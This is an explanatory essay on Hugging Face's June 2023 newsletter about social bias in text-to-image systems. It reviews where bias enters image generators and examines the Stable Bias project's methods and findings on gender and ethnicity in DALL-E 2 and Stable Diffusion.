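# Hugging Face's 2023 newsletter on bias in text-to-image models

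## What the newsletter is and what it claims

Text-to-image systems turn a written prompt, such as "a house in Beijing", into a picture. They learn to do this from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and their pictures tend to repeat the skews and stereotypes of those collections. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4*, subtitled "Bias in Text-to-Image Models", is a short essay on this problem, published on 26 June 2023. Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a public website where people share machine-learning models and datasets.

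The newsletter's thesis is its one-line summary at the top: "We need better ways of evaluating bias in text-to-image models". Users were uploading thousands of these models to the Hugging Face Hub at the time, and the authors knew of no standard benchmark or dataset for measuring bias in them. Without one, there is no agreed way to tell which of two models is more biased or to show that a developer's fix worked.

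Seven people wrote the issue. The byline on Hugging Face's site is "sasha and 6 others", with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the company, listed first. The site also lists the issue among the articles on Nazneen Rajani's profile and under Elizabeth Allendorf's name.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) came out on 22 September 2022 with a promise of an issue at every equinox and solstice. The people behind it, the "Ethics and Society regulars", were an open group of staff from across the company. They chose not to be a dedicated ethics team because they wanted everyone at the company to share the responsibility. Their second issue, which Hugging Face lists as "Let's talk about bias!", covered bias in general. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* covered openness, including what the company may do once users flag a harmful model, from lowering its visibility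 to disabling access. The fourth issue, on bias in text-to-image models, appeared on schedule in June 2023, a few days after the solstice. Later issues came less often. Hugging Face dates the seventh, on AI agents, to 13 January 2025, when a seasonal newsletter would have reached its tenth.

The fourth issue also reported on Hugging Face's new content policy and a session on bias that the group had helped lead at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) built the policy around consent as a core value. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗* summarised the company's advice on AI accountability to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Hugging Face had asked for good documentation inside companies and access for outsiders who want to check it.

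Most of the issue's evidence comes from Stable Bias, a research project that Luccioni led. Its first results appeared in March, three months before the newsletter, in *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. *Bias Assessment of Text-to-Image Models* (Luccioni, Fourrier and colleagues), a poster for a Women in Machine Learning workshop, had already presented a case study. The newsletter is therefore partly a popular account of its authors' own research, and agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. One sentence, on bias being present in all machine-learning models, appears in both almost word for word.

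Newer systems have since replaced all three. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, April 2024) cites DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini as examples of what the technology can do, and a later comparison tool, Hugging Face's *text-to-image-bias*, covers Stable Diffusion 3. Research has also expanded from three systems to the more than 100 models examined in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Any finding about DALL-E 2 now describes an old product. The newsletter's account of where bias can enter is less dated, because it concerns how developers build such systems.

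### How a text-to-image system makes a picture

Developers begin with pairs of images and the text that accompanied them on web pages. The best-known public collection, LAION-5B, has more than five billion pairs. It is divided into three parts: pairs with English captions, pairs with captions in other languages, and pairs with captions whose language software could not identify.

Nobody can look through five billion images, so other models do the filtering. *Cultural Biases in Generative AI*, a project page on the subject, lists some of the scores that come with each image-caption pair in LAION. According to the page, an image counts as watermarked when a classifier puts the probability above 0.8, and as unsafe at a probability of 0.5. By those rules, 2.9% of the English part is unsafe and 6.1% has a watermark. Another score measures how well the caption and image match. It uses CLIP, an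 OpenAI model that converts images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a caption that describes its image well scores higher than an unrelated one. Developers can then keep whatever subset they like, such as only images that a classifier rates as attractive or as safe for work.

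Then comes training. The systems in the newsletter are diffusion systems, meaning that at their centre is a model that makes images by removing noise. To train it, developers take an image from the collection and mix in random noise, a little more at each step, until nothing of the image remains visible. In the usual notation the noisy image at step *t* is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The model receives the noisy image, the step number and an embedding of the caption. In the common version its task is to estimate ε, the noise, so that a program can subtract some of it. Over a great many images it becomes good at undoing one step of damage, with the caption as a hint about what lies underneath. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed form of the image, in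 what researchers call a latent space: the internal numerical space in which a model represents images while it generates them.

To generate an image, the user types a prompt, which a text encoder such as CLIP converts into embeddings. The program then creates random noise, and the diffusion model removes it step by step, moving towards an image that fits the prompt. The noise contains no original image to recover, so the model creates one, using what it learned from its training data to fill in details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the age or sex of "a manager" or the colour of a dress. The same prompt produces a different picture when the starting noise is different.

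Some steps happen outside the diffusion model. Many products run a safety filter on the finished picture and block it if the filter detects, for example, nudity. Some also reword or extend the user's prompt before the encoder receives it.

Luccioni and colleagues prefer to speak of text-to-image "systems" because, they write, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 are made of components that all contribute to the final image, and each can introduce or amplify social bias. They add that researchers understand many of these effects poorly even in isolation, and understand their interactions even less. The newsletter uses "models" in its title and "systems" in much of its text. The distinction matters in practice because a skewed set of pictures is not enough to identify which component skewed it. Somebody who retrains the diffusion model may find that the fault was in the text encoder.

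### What the authors mean by bias

The issue illustrates social bias with two types of example and gives no formal definition. In the first type, a visual feature appears too often or too rarely, as when every office worker in a system's pictures wears a tie. In the second, a system falls back on a cultural or geographical stereotype, as when all its brides wear white dresses and veils, although a bride in many parts of the world might wear a red sari. Social bias in this sense is a systematic skew or stereotype in how a system depicts groups of people and cultures. This is narrower than the general usage in machine learning, where, as Luccioni and colleagues note, "bias" also covers dataset flaws and worse model performance for some groups.

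Bias of this kind is a property of all the pictures a system produces for a prompt, so a single striking image, like those shared on social media, is weak evidence for or against it. One picture of an office worker in a tie is fine, but it would be odd if all of a hundred pictures showed ties. To show bias, a researcher has to generate many pictures, count them, and decide what count would have been right. That decision is difficult because the true share of office workers who wear ties, for example, depends on the country and the decade.

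The bride example is harder to judge. The newsletter compares the system's output with brides around the world, and a system that draws only white dresses fails by that standard. But somebody in Ohio who types the English word "bride" may expect a white dress, and the output could be quite accurate as a summary of the photographs that English speakers label "bride". Choosing between these standards means deciding what the system ought to show. The newsletter does not describe the difficulty this way, but the authors seem to have it in mind when they describe bias and values as very closely related.

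The newsletter also claims, much more broadly, that all machine-learning models contain biases because people build them, and that technology in general does too. If that is true, there is little point in asking whether a system is biased. It is more useful to measure how strongly it is biased, in which direction, and whom the bias harms. I think this is a better argument for the newsletter's thesis than any single example in it.

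How much a skew matters depends on how the images are used. A graphic designer who gets a row of identical brides can change the prompt and try again. The newsletter contrasts this with a tool built on DALL-E 2 to help forensic artists draw police sketches of suspects. There, a stereotype about who looks like a criminal could enter an investigation, and the witness or officer using the tool may have no reason to notice it.

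### The claim about English and Western values

The newsletter's main example of cultural bias compares results for the prompt "a house in Beijing" from ERNIE-ViLG, Baidu's Chinese-language system, and Stable Diffusion 2.1. It shows the pictures side by side and calls the difference noticeable. Its explanation is that training data mainly in English "probably convey rather Western values" and so lead to stereotyped pictures of distant cultures.

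The argument is that English captions come disproportionately from people in Western countries, who photograph and describe Beijing largely as visitors or from afar, so their pictures lean towards what outsiders find typical. A system that learns from these pictures then presents the outsider's Beijing as the ordinary one. This is plausible, and there is support for the starting point. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2023 Stanford policy brief by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, describes the training sets of systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E as primarily in English, and adds that users often do not know this. The proportion of English depends on the developer's choices. Going by the names of LAION's parts, only about two billion of its five billion image-caption pairs have English captions, so a system trained on the whole collection would learn from rather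 different data than one trained on the English part alone.

Caption language is also only a rough indicator of culture. People in Lagos and Mumbai caption photographs in English too, so a collection captioned entirely in English could still contain many red saris. The cultures a collection represents depend on who took the pictures and what they show.

The Beijing comparison is weak evidence. It consists of one prompt given to two systems from different developers, who used different images and designs, so the language of the captions is only one of several possible explanations for the contrast. The newsletter also includes no photographs of actual houses in Beijing, which a reader would need in order to judge whether ERNIE-ViLG's version is more accurate or just less familiar. A proper test would train the same system twice, changing only where the captioned images came from, but that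 is expensive. Changing the language of the prompt is easier, but it mostly tests the text encoder. The example works well enough as an illustration of what cultural bias might look like, but it doesn't justify much more confidence than the newsletter's "probably".

### The plan of the issue

After the Beijing example, the authors give what they call a non-exhaustive list of five places where bias can enter: the training data, the filtering of that data, the use of CLIP at inference (when a system generates pictures), the latent space, and the safety filters that run afterwards. The list expands on a passage in the March preprint, where Luccioni and colleagues warned that nobody had yet fully explored any of the sources they named.

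The newsletter then describes three ways to detect bias. People can browse a system's output with interactive tools, such as those from the Stable Bias project. They can also red-team the system, deliberately prompting it to find failures, or run evaluations and publish the results in the model's documentation. The newsletter says these methods are unlikely to be enough, because bias is tied to social and historical conditions that technology alone cannot fix. It ends with an open question: if developers build systems to depict society as it should be, whose values should decide what that looks like?

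## Where bias enters an image generator

The newsletter has only a few sentences on each of the five sources of bias it lists. Later research has filled in much of the detail, though far more for the training data than for the safety filters.

### Training data

Hugging Face says researchers have found biases and harmful associations in the datasets LAION-5B, MS-COCO and VQA v2.0, and warns that these problems can "percolate" into models. Developers use MS-COCO for captioning images and VQA v2.0 for answering questions about them, so LAION-5B is the relevant one for image generators.

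A diffusion model uses patterns from its training data to fill in details that a prompt doesn't specify. If most of the engineers in the training images are men, the prompt "an engineer" will most likely produce an image of a man.

Web image collections do not come with labels describing the people in them, which makes such skews hard to measure. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, added labels to a LAION collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs. Their software found about 200 million people who were large enough in the frame to classify, and labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It could not assign a race to more than half, but classified about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as in the next largest group, Black people.

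The captions are also skewed. In the paper's analysis of pictures captioned with any of 63 words connected with crime, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Other associations are harder to count. *GLEaN* (2026), for example, describes samples from the English-language part of LAION in which nurses are associated with dolls and sexualised costumes.

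All these labels record how software classifies people's appearance. This is an unreliable way to label race and ethnicity, but human judgement is hardly more reliable. Two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether skews in the training data carry over to the models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in matching LAION-400M images with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories. This is the best available support for the newsletter's first source of bias, although LAION-400M is a stand-in for the parts of the larger LAION-5B that Stable Diffusion was trained on. A similar test for race was inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions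 came with pictures of non-white people.

The newsletter's own evidence is weaker. It cites the Stable Bias project and shows DALL-E 2's pictures of CEOs and managers, which lack diversity. But Stable Bias audits outputs, and Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to trace a bias to the training data or any other single source.

### Do models make the skew worse?

The newsletter also says that AI systems are likely to amplify society's biases. Comparing a system's pictures with the real workforce can show that the pictures are more skewed, but not whether the model or its training data caused the difference. To separate the two, researchers compare generated pictures with training pictures, and call it bias amplification when the generated ones are more skewed. The straight line that Girrbach and colleagues found does not show whether a model amplifies bias, because a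 model that doubled every skew in its data would also produce a straight line.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification for 62 occupations. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 four prompts that name no gender, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt and occupation. For comparison they drew 500 training images per occupation from LAION, choosing captions that contained the occupation's name. CLIP then sorted the faces into male and female. Their measure is

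A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is positive when the generated images are more lopsided. Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones, which gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

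Training captions differ from the prompts because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Of the training images that show female mechanics, 68% have a caption with an explicit gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A search of the captions for "mechanic" therefore collects many examples of "female mechanic", although the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Women are 40% of the engineers whose captions name a gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The generated images of engineers also show 10% women, so using the captions without gender words as the baseline (T = 10) gives zero amplification.

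Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with training captions that were more and more like the prompts:

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without a gender word | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

Matching captions to the prompt by wording helps because it also matches them by meaning. Captions with the word "president" include the presidents of business associations and of basketball operations, while the model's pictures for "president" mostly suggest a head of state. The captions closest to the prompt are also mostly about American presidents.

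A final test used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because many of the captions state the gender and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points.

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from the method of comparison. The rest varied by prompt. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so a researcher who tried only one prompt could have found little amplification or a lot. The analysis also excluded occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation, although the model clearly departs from its data in those cases.

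This changes what a developer should fix, although it doesn't help the person who types "an engineer" and gets nine men in ten pictures. Adding pictures of women engineers may achieve little if every caption calls them "female engineer", because the pictures captioned just "engineer" would still show men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

### Filtering before training

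Developers often remove violent and sexual images from a dataset so that the model does not learn to produce them. The newsletter's second claim is that this filtering introduces its own biases. The claim relies on an experiment by OpenAI, which built image classifiers to filter the training data of DALL-E 2. OpenAI tuned the classifiers to miss as few prohibited images as possible, and accepted that they would wrongly flag many others. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

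To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, another of its image generators, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. Any systematic difference between them should therefore come from the filter. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered dataset produced almost only men.

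OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests that the difference may arise because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, or because the classifiers themselves are biased.

The word counts show a real but modest skew. If a dataset began with equal mentions of both words, these cuts would leave "woman" with about 48% of the mentions. A shift of two points seems too small to explain why the CEOs were almost all male. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the pictures relevant to this prompt, or the model may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no count of the CEO pictures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

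OpenAI's remedy was to give extra weight to the kinds of image that its filters had disproportionately removed. It explains the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted like this. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to estimate, for any image, whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, starting from even odds. The weight of an image is

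P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such an image is four times as likely to appear in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that survived the filter counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because it wanted to find broad categories that had become too rare, and a powerful classifier might have learned the filters' exact rule instead.

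Reweighting brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of those in the unfiltered data. After OpenAI trained it further with the new weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had gone wrong. Reweighting addressed only the bias that the filters had added. The unfiltered model already favoured male CEOs, which OpenAI treated as a separate problem.

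Developers also filter for quality, which the newsletter does not discuss. LAION's builders used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and discarded the pairs that scored too low. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) examined the same procedure on CommonPool, a comparable web collection. In a sample of about 11,000 images with a single face, male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter kept 48% of English captions but no more than 35% of those in any other common language, and it was unusually likely to discard captions that mention gay or transgender people.

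This is better evidence for the newsletter's concern about Western values than its example of two houses in Beijing. However, Hong and colleagues caution that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, in which case the filter could be responding partly to the quality of the text.

Filtering might also explain why DALL-E 2 was the least diverse of the three systems in *Stable Bias*, and Luccioni and colleagues cite OpenAI's experiment in their discussion of where bias comes from. But DALL-E 2 also differs from Stable Diffusion in its training images and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. OpenAI also reweighted DALL-E 2's data to cancel that effect, so if the correction worked, the filters should explain little of the gap. Comparing the two versions of Stable Diffusion doesn't isolate the effect either, because they use different text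 encoders, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) notes.

### The text encoder

The third source of bias in the newsletter is CLIP, used as the text encoder. Hugging Face writes that CLIP treats images labelled white, middle-aged and male as the default. This means that a word such as "person" fits one group more closely than others. Hugging Face is concerned that a prompt that doesn't specify gender or ethnicity will then reach the diffusion model as if it had specified a white man.

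Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, turned this concern into a theorem. Write e(·) for the embedding of a prompt, and suppose that

‖e("nurse") − e("woman nurse")‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

Here T is the length of the denoising process, and L limits how strongly the diffusion model can react to a small change in the embedding. Under this condition, the two prompts produce nearly the same range of pictures, in the sense that the probability of getting an image from any given set differs by at most ε between them. If the encoder barely separates "nurse" from "woman nurse", nearly all the nurses will be women. The paper acknowledges that the condition is extremely strong, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't show that it operates in a real system.

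They also trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The model used an older set of word embeddings in which "nurse" lies closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Despite the balanced pictures, 59.6% of the generated nurses were women and 55.4% of the philosophers were men, while "person" gave an almost even split.

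These results are in the expected direction, but they rest on only 109 usable pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers. Tossing a fair coin for each picture would produce a split at least as uneven as the nurses' about one time in twenty, and one at least as uneven as the philosophers' about one time in four.

Wu and colleagues looked for gender bias inside Stable Diffusion. They wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in the gender word, such as "person", "woman" and "man", and started all three from the same random noise. At every stage, they measured how similar the neutral version was to each of the others. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral text embedding had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine one and 0.909 to the feminine one. After denoising, the figures were 0.798 and 0.770. The finished neutral images were also more similar to the masculine ones, including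 in things the prompt did not mention, such as background objects.

According to the paper, gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the later stages, but the diffusion model probably adds a good deal as well. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a different encoder, the gap between masculine and feminine at the text stage was only 0.002, about a tenth of the gap in version 1.4. After denoising it was 0.023, almost as large as in version 1.4. Similarity scores from different encoders are not strictly comparable, however.

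When Girrbach and colleagues examined versions of the CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, they found that the gender balance of the training images predicted most of the models' gender bias, much as it did for Stable Diffusion. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on the original CLIP, because the company has not released the training data. For the same reason, Seshadri and colleagues could not say how much of the amplification they measured was due to the encoder.

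### Latent space and sampling settings

The newsletter says little about how bias enters through the latent space, the fourth item in its list. It reports that researchers have begun to steer generation along directions such as gender, as in the Fair Diffusion project, and calls for more work on how these spaces are organised. *SCALEX* (2025), one such effort, compares a model's internal representation of a prompt that doesn't specify gender, such as "a doctor", with those of male and female versions to see which is closer. This can show that the model has a default gender for a prompt. But training shapes the latent space, so such a default may simply reflect skew in the training data.

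The newsletter's list leaves out the settings with which a user or a product runs a finished model. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, showed that these settings can raise or lower bias without any retraining. One of them is the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the program calculates

s(prompt) + w · [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)]

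where s is the model's estimate of how to change the noisy image and w is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and a larger w exaggerates it. This pushes pictures towards the typical example of whatever the prompt names, and for many occupations the typical example is a man.

On small datasets with a known, deliberate skew, the same model was less biased than its data at low guidance with few steps, and more biased at high guidance. The number of denoising steps also affected bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. A score for image quality levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising.

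The test used only one prompt on Stable Diffusion, and no setting produced a nearly balanced set of lawyers. Still, two auditors could test the same model and disagree about how biased it is because they used different settings.

### Safety filters after generation

The newsletter reports that Stable Diffusion's safety filter mostly caught sexual content and missed other disturbing material. The filter would show social bias, in the sense of the newsletter's other examples, only if it blocked harmless pictures of some groups more often than others. For example, if a model generates 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and the filter wrongly blocks ten of the women and two of the men, the user receives 40 pictures of women and 48 of men even though the model's output was balanced.

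OpenAI's experience with filtering training data makes this plausible, since a classifier that links women with sexual content could make the same mistake on generated pictures. Filters that block prompts by keyword carry a similar risk. Luccioni and colleagues cite evidence that keyword methods disproportionately affect marginalised groups, but they describe the biases of safety filters in image generators as poorly understood and largely undocumented.

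## How Stable Bias measures bias, and what it found

The people in generated images don't exist, so they can't report their gender or ethnicity the way census respondents can. *Identity Representation in Diffusion Models*, one of the apps in Hugging Face's Stable Bias project, states that gender and ethnicity exist only in interactions between people, so nobody should assign either to a synthetic figure.

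Many audits do it anyway, with software that sorts the faces into categories that the researchers chose.

Pictures contain cues that viewers read as gender or ethnicity, and Luccioni and colleagues wanted to measure the skew in those cues without labelling any individual picture. They generated reference pictures from prompts that name a gender and an ethnicity, then checked which of these most resembled the pictures of each profession.

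### Reference pictures in place of labels

The reference pictures, or identity images, come from the prompt "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". The gender slot has four options: "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person". The ethnicity slot has 17 options: 16 terms, such as "Black", "Latinx" and "Pacific Islander", and a blank. Each of the three systems generated ten pictures for each of the 68 resulting prompts, for a total of 2,040. The prompt includes "at work" because pictures of professions usually have a workplace in the background.

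The profession images come from the prompt "Photo portrait of a [job]". In the March 2023 preprint, Luccioni and colleagues used 150 jobs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and 20 adjectives that research on job advertisements had linked with men or women. Each job appeared once alone and once with each adjective, for a total of 3,150 prompts. Each system generated ten images per prompt, or 31,500 in all. The later version, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers 146 jobs and leaves the adjectives out of its main analysis.

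To compare pictures, the researchers converted each one into an embedding with BLIP, a visual question-answering model, which takes a picture and a question and produces a short answer. They used the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" and averaged the model's internal representations of the question's words after it had processed the picture. Luccioni and colleagues chose this method because the question focuses the embedding on the person. They also tried CLIP, but BLIP's embeddings grouped pictures with the same gender and ethnicity words more tightly.

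A clustering program then sorted the 2,040 identity images. It started with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the spread within clusters. The researchers made versions with 12, 24 and 48 clusters. The program then placed each profession image in the cluster with the closest average embedding.

A cluster is a region of similar-looking pictures, and its contents can be quite mixed. The most important one in the 12-cluster version is cluster 4. Of the prompts used to generate its pictures, 56% use the word "man", 42% use just "person", and none use "woman". For ethnicity, 29% use "White", 28% use "Caucasian", 29% specify none, and most of the rest use "Hispanic", "Latino" or "Latinx". A picture of a CEO assigned to cluster 4 resembles this group more than it resembles the other eleven.

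Even before professions are considered, Cluster 4 shows that when the user doesn't specify an ethnicity, the systems tend to draw someone who looks like the people they draw for "White". Only one identity prompt in 17 leaves out ethnicity, yet these prompts produced more than a quarter of the cluster's pictures.

### Diversity as entropy

The preprint's main score measures how evenly a system's profession images spread over the clusters. The score is the entropy

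H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pictures in cluster i. It is 0 if every picture falls in one cluster. With 12 clusters the maximum is log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, when each holds a twelfth of the pictures.

DALL-E 2's shares in its eight main clusters were 74.0, 13.1, 5.8, 0.1, 1.5, 3.3, 1.6 and 0.4%. The largest, cluster 4, contributes −0.740 × log₂ 0.740 = 0.32 bits to the entropy. The next two largest contribute 0.38 and 0.24 bits, and the other five add 0.39, for a total of about 1.33. The preprint's figure is 1.36. The remaining four clusters, which hold about 0.2% of the pictures, account for most of the difference.

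Entropy (H) is hard to picture in bits, so for the profession images, the last column of this table gives 2^H, the number of equally full clusters that would have the same entropy.

| System | Identity images (bits) | Profession images (bits) | Equally full clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.43 | 1.86 | 3.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.35 | 1.36 | 2.6 |

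All three systems score close to the maximum on the identity images, partly because the researchers built the clusters from these images and kept them fairly balanced. But the three scores are also nearly equal, so DALL-E 2 could draw about as wide a range of people as the others when the prompt specified them. The systems differ when the prompt specifies only a job.

The ranking is the same with 48 clusters, and with CLIP embeddings instead of BLIP's, but the gaps between models are less stable. With 12 clusters, DALL-E 2 trails Stable Diffusion 2 by 0.50 bits under BLIP and by only 0.18 under CLIP. The finding that DALL-E 2 was the least diverse of the three models is therefore firmer than any estimate of how far behind it was.

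Entropy doesn't depend on which clusters the images fall into, so a system that put 74% of its pictures in a cluster of Black women could score the same as DALL-E 2. Luccioni and colleagues therefore also report each cluster's share of the images. Two of the 12 clusters come mainly from prompts with "Black", "African-American" or "Multiracial". Together they hold 6.9% of the profession images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 7.2% of those from Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.5% of those from DALL-E 2.

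Low scores for single jobs also need context. All of DALL-E 2's truck drivers fell in cluster 4, so their entropy is zero, but 92% of American truck drivers are men. Some of the least diverse jobs for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were ones it associated with women, with 95% of its receptionists and 94% of its nutritionists falling in a cluster built mostly from "woman" prompts.

### From even diversity to the real workforce

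The standard that Stable Bias uses to measure bias changed between the paper's two versions. In the preprint, the stated assumptions are that pictures of professions should be diverse in gender and ethnicity, and that the mix should be the same for every profession. A system that drew truck drivers with the same gender and ethnic mix as those in the United States would fail this standard.

The preprint includes some workforce figures, but they are central to the NeurIPS version. Luccioni and colleagues ranked the 146 jobs by the share of women among their workers and divided the list into fifths. They then compared each fifth with the share of pictures in "woman" clusters, meaning those of the 24 clusters in which "woman" is one of the two most common gender terms.

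| Jobs, by share of women | Women in the workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL-E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to the real share of women in the jobs with the lowest and highest shares, but it underrepresents women in the jobs between. It shows mostly men in jobs that men and women do in nearly equal numbers. DALL-E 2 underrepresents women much more. Even in jobs where women are two thirds of the workers, about four in five of its images fall outside the "woman" clusters. The choice of standard matters a lot when judging its result for the fifth of jobs with the highest share of women. Its share of 56.3% is close to an even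 split, which would look good under the preprint's assumptions, but it is 30 points below the real share of women in those jobs.

The researchers then ranked the jobs by share of Black workers and did the same analysis. In the highest fifth, Black people are 22.1% of the workforce, while the "Black" clusters hold 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 16.1% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 4.5% from DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2's share stays between 3.4 and 5.3% in every fifth, so it draws few people who resemble the "Black" reference pictures whatever the job, and hardly reflects the racial make-up of the workforce. All three systems under-represent these clusters overall, as the paper reports, but in the two fifths with the fewest Black workers, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is slightly above the workforce figure.

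The workforce figures in these comparisons count people who reported their own gender or race, while the picture figures count images by resemblance. The match between the two is especially loose for the "Black" clusters. In one of them, "Southeast Asian" is the most common ethnicity in the prompts and "Black" is second, yet that cluster holds more profession images than either of the clusters where "Black" comes first. The paper's margins of error, mostly about half a point, cover only chance variation, so a gap of two points means little. DALL-E 2's gap of 41 points in the middle fifth for women is far too large to dismiss.

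A second method supports the results for gender. An image-captioning model captioned each profession image, and nearly 98% of the captions contained a gendered word. Of those captions, 38.0% mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL-E 2, while women make up 47.0% of the workforce. The averages of the five rows in the table above, which came from a different model, are almost the same, at 38.6%, 33.6% and 17.6%.

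The systems also differed widely on individual jobs. Women make up 92% of American hairdressers. They appear in 94% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of hairdressers, 67% for Stable Diffusion 2's and 12.5% for DALL-E 2's.

The researchers also had BLIP answer its question about appearance in a word or short phrase. The averages were similar, but fewer than half the answers contained a gendered word, which makes the figures for some jobs useless. By this measure, 100% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's police officers were women, compared with 10% based on the captions, presumably because hardly any answers for that job mentioned gender.

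The NeurIPS version also extends the test to 11 of the most downloaded text-to-image models on the Hub. All of them started from a Stable Diffusion model, yet the diversity of their images differed, and a model's results for gender did not always match its results for ethnicity. Adapting a model can evidently change its social bias, perhaps without the developer noticing.

### The 97% figure

The project's best-known finding is that DALL-E 2 "generated white men 97% of the time" for prompts like "CEO" or "director". The figure comes from Heikkilä's (2023) MIT Technology Review story, *See how biased AI image models are for yourself*. Short notices such as *See how biased AI image models are* repeated it.

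The preprint reports a similar number with a different meaning. It found that 98.1% of DALL-E 2's CEO images and 97.6% of its director images were closer to cluster 4 than to any of the other 11 clusters. Nobody classified the people in these images as white men, and each cluster covers a wide range of appearances because there are only 12.

Dividing the images into more clusters produces a lower figure. On the project's demo page, which uses 24 clusters, Hugging Face combines the two that come mostly from "man", "White" and "Caucasian" prompts. Together they contain 87.7% of DALL-E 2's CEO images, 78.1% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 43.3% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's. DALL-E 2's figure drops from 98% to 88% because the cluster boundaries changed, since the pictures are the same.

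The "men" half of the popular claim is well supported. Every caption that gave a gender for DALL-E 2's CEOs mentioned a man, even though the prompts included "compassionate CEO". The only evidence for the "white" half is the clusters. Gender explains little of the difference between the systems. The captions also mention men for 90% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's CEOs, but fewer than half of its CEO images landed in the two clusters, because its CEOs looked less like the reference pictures of white men.

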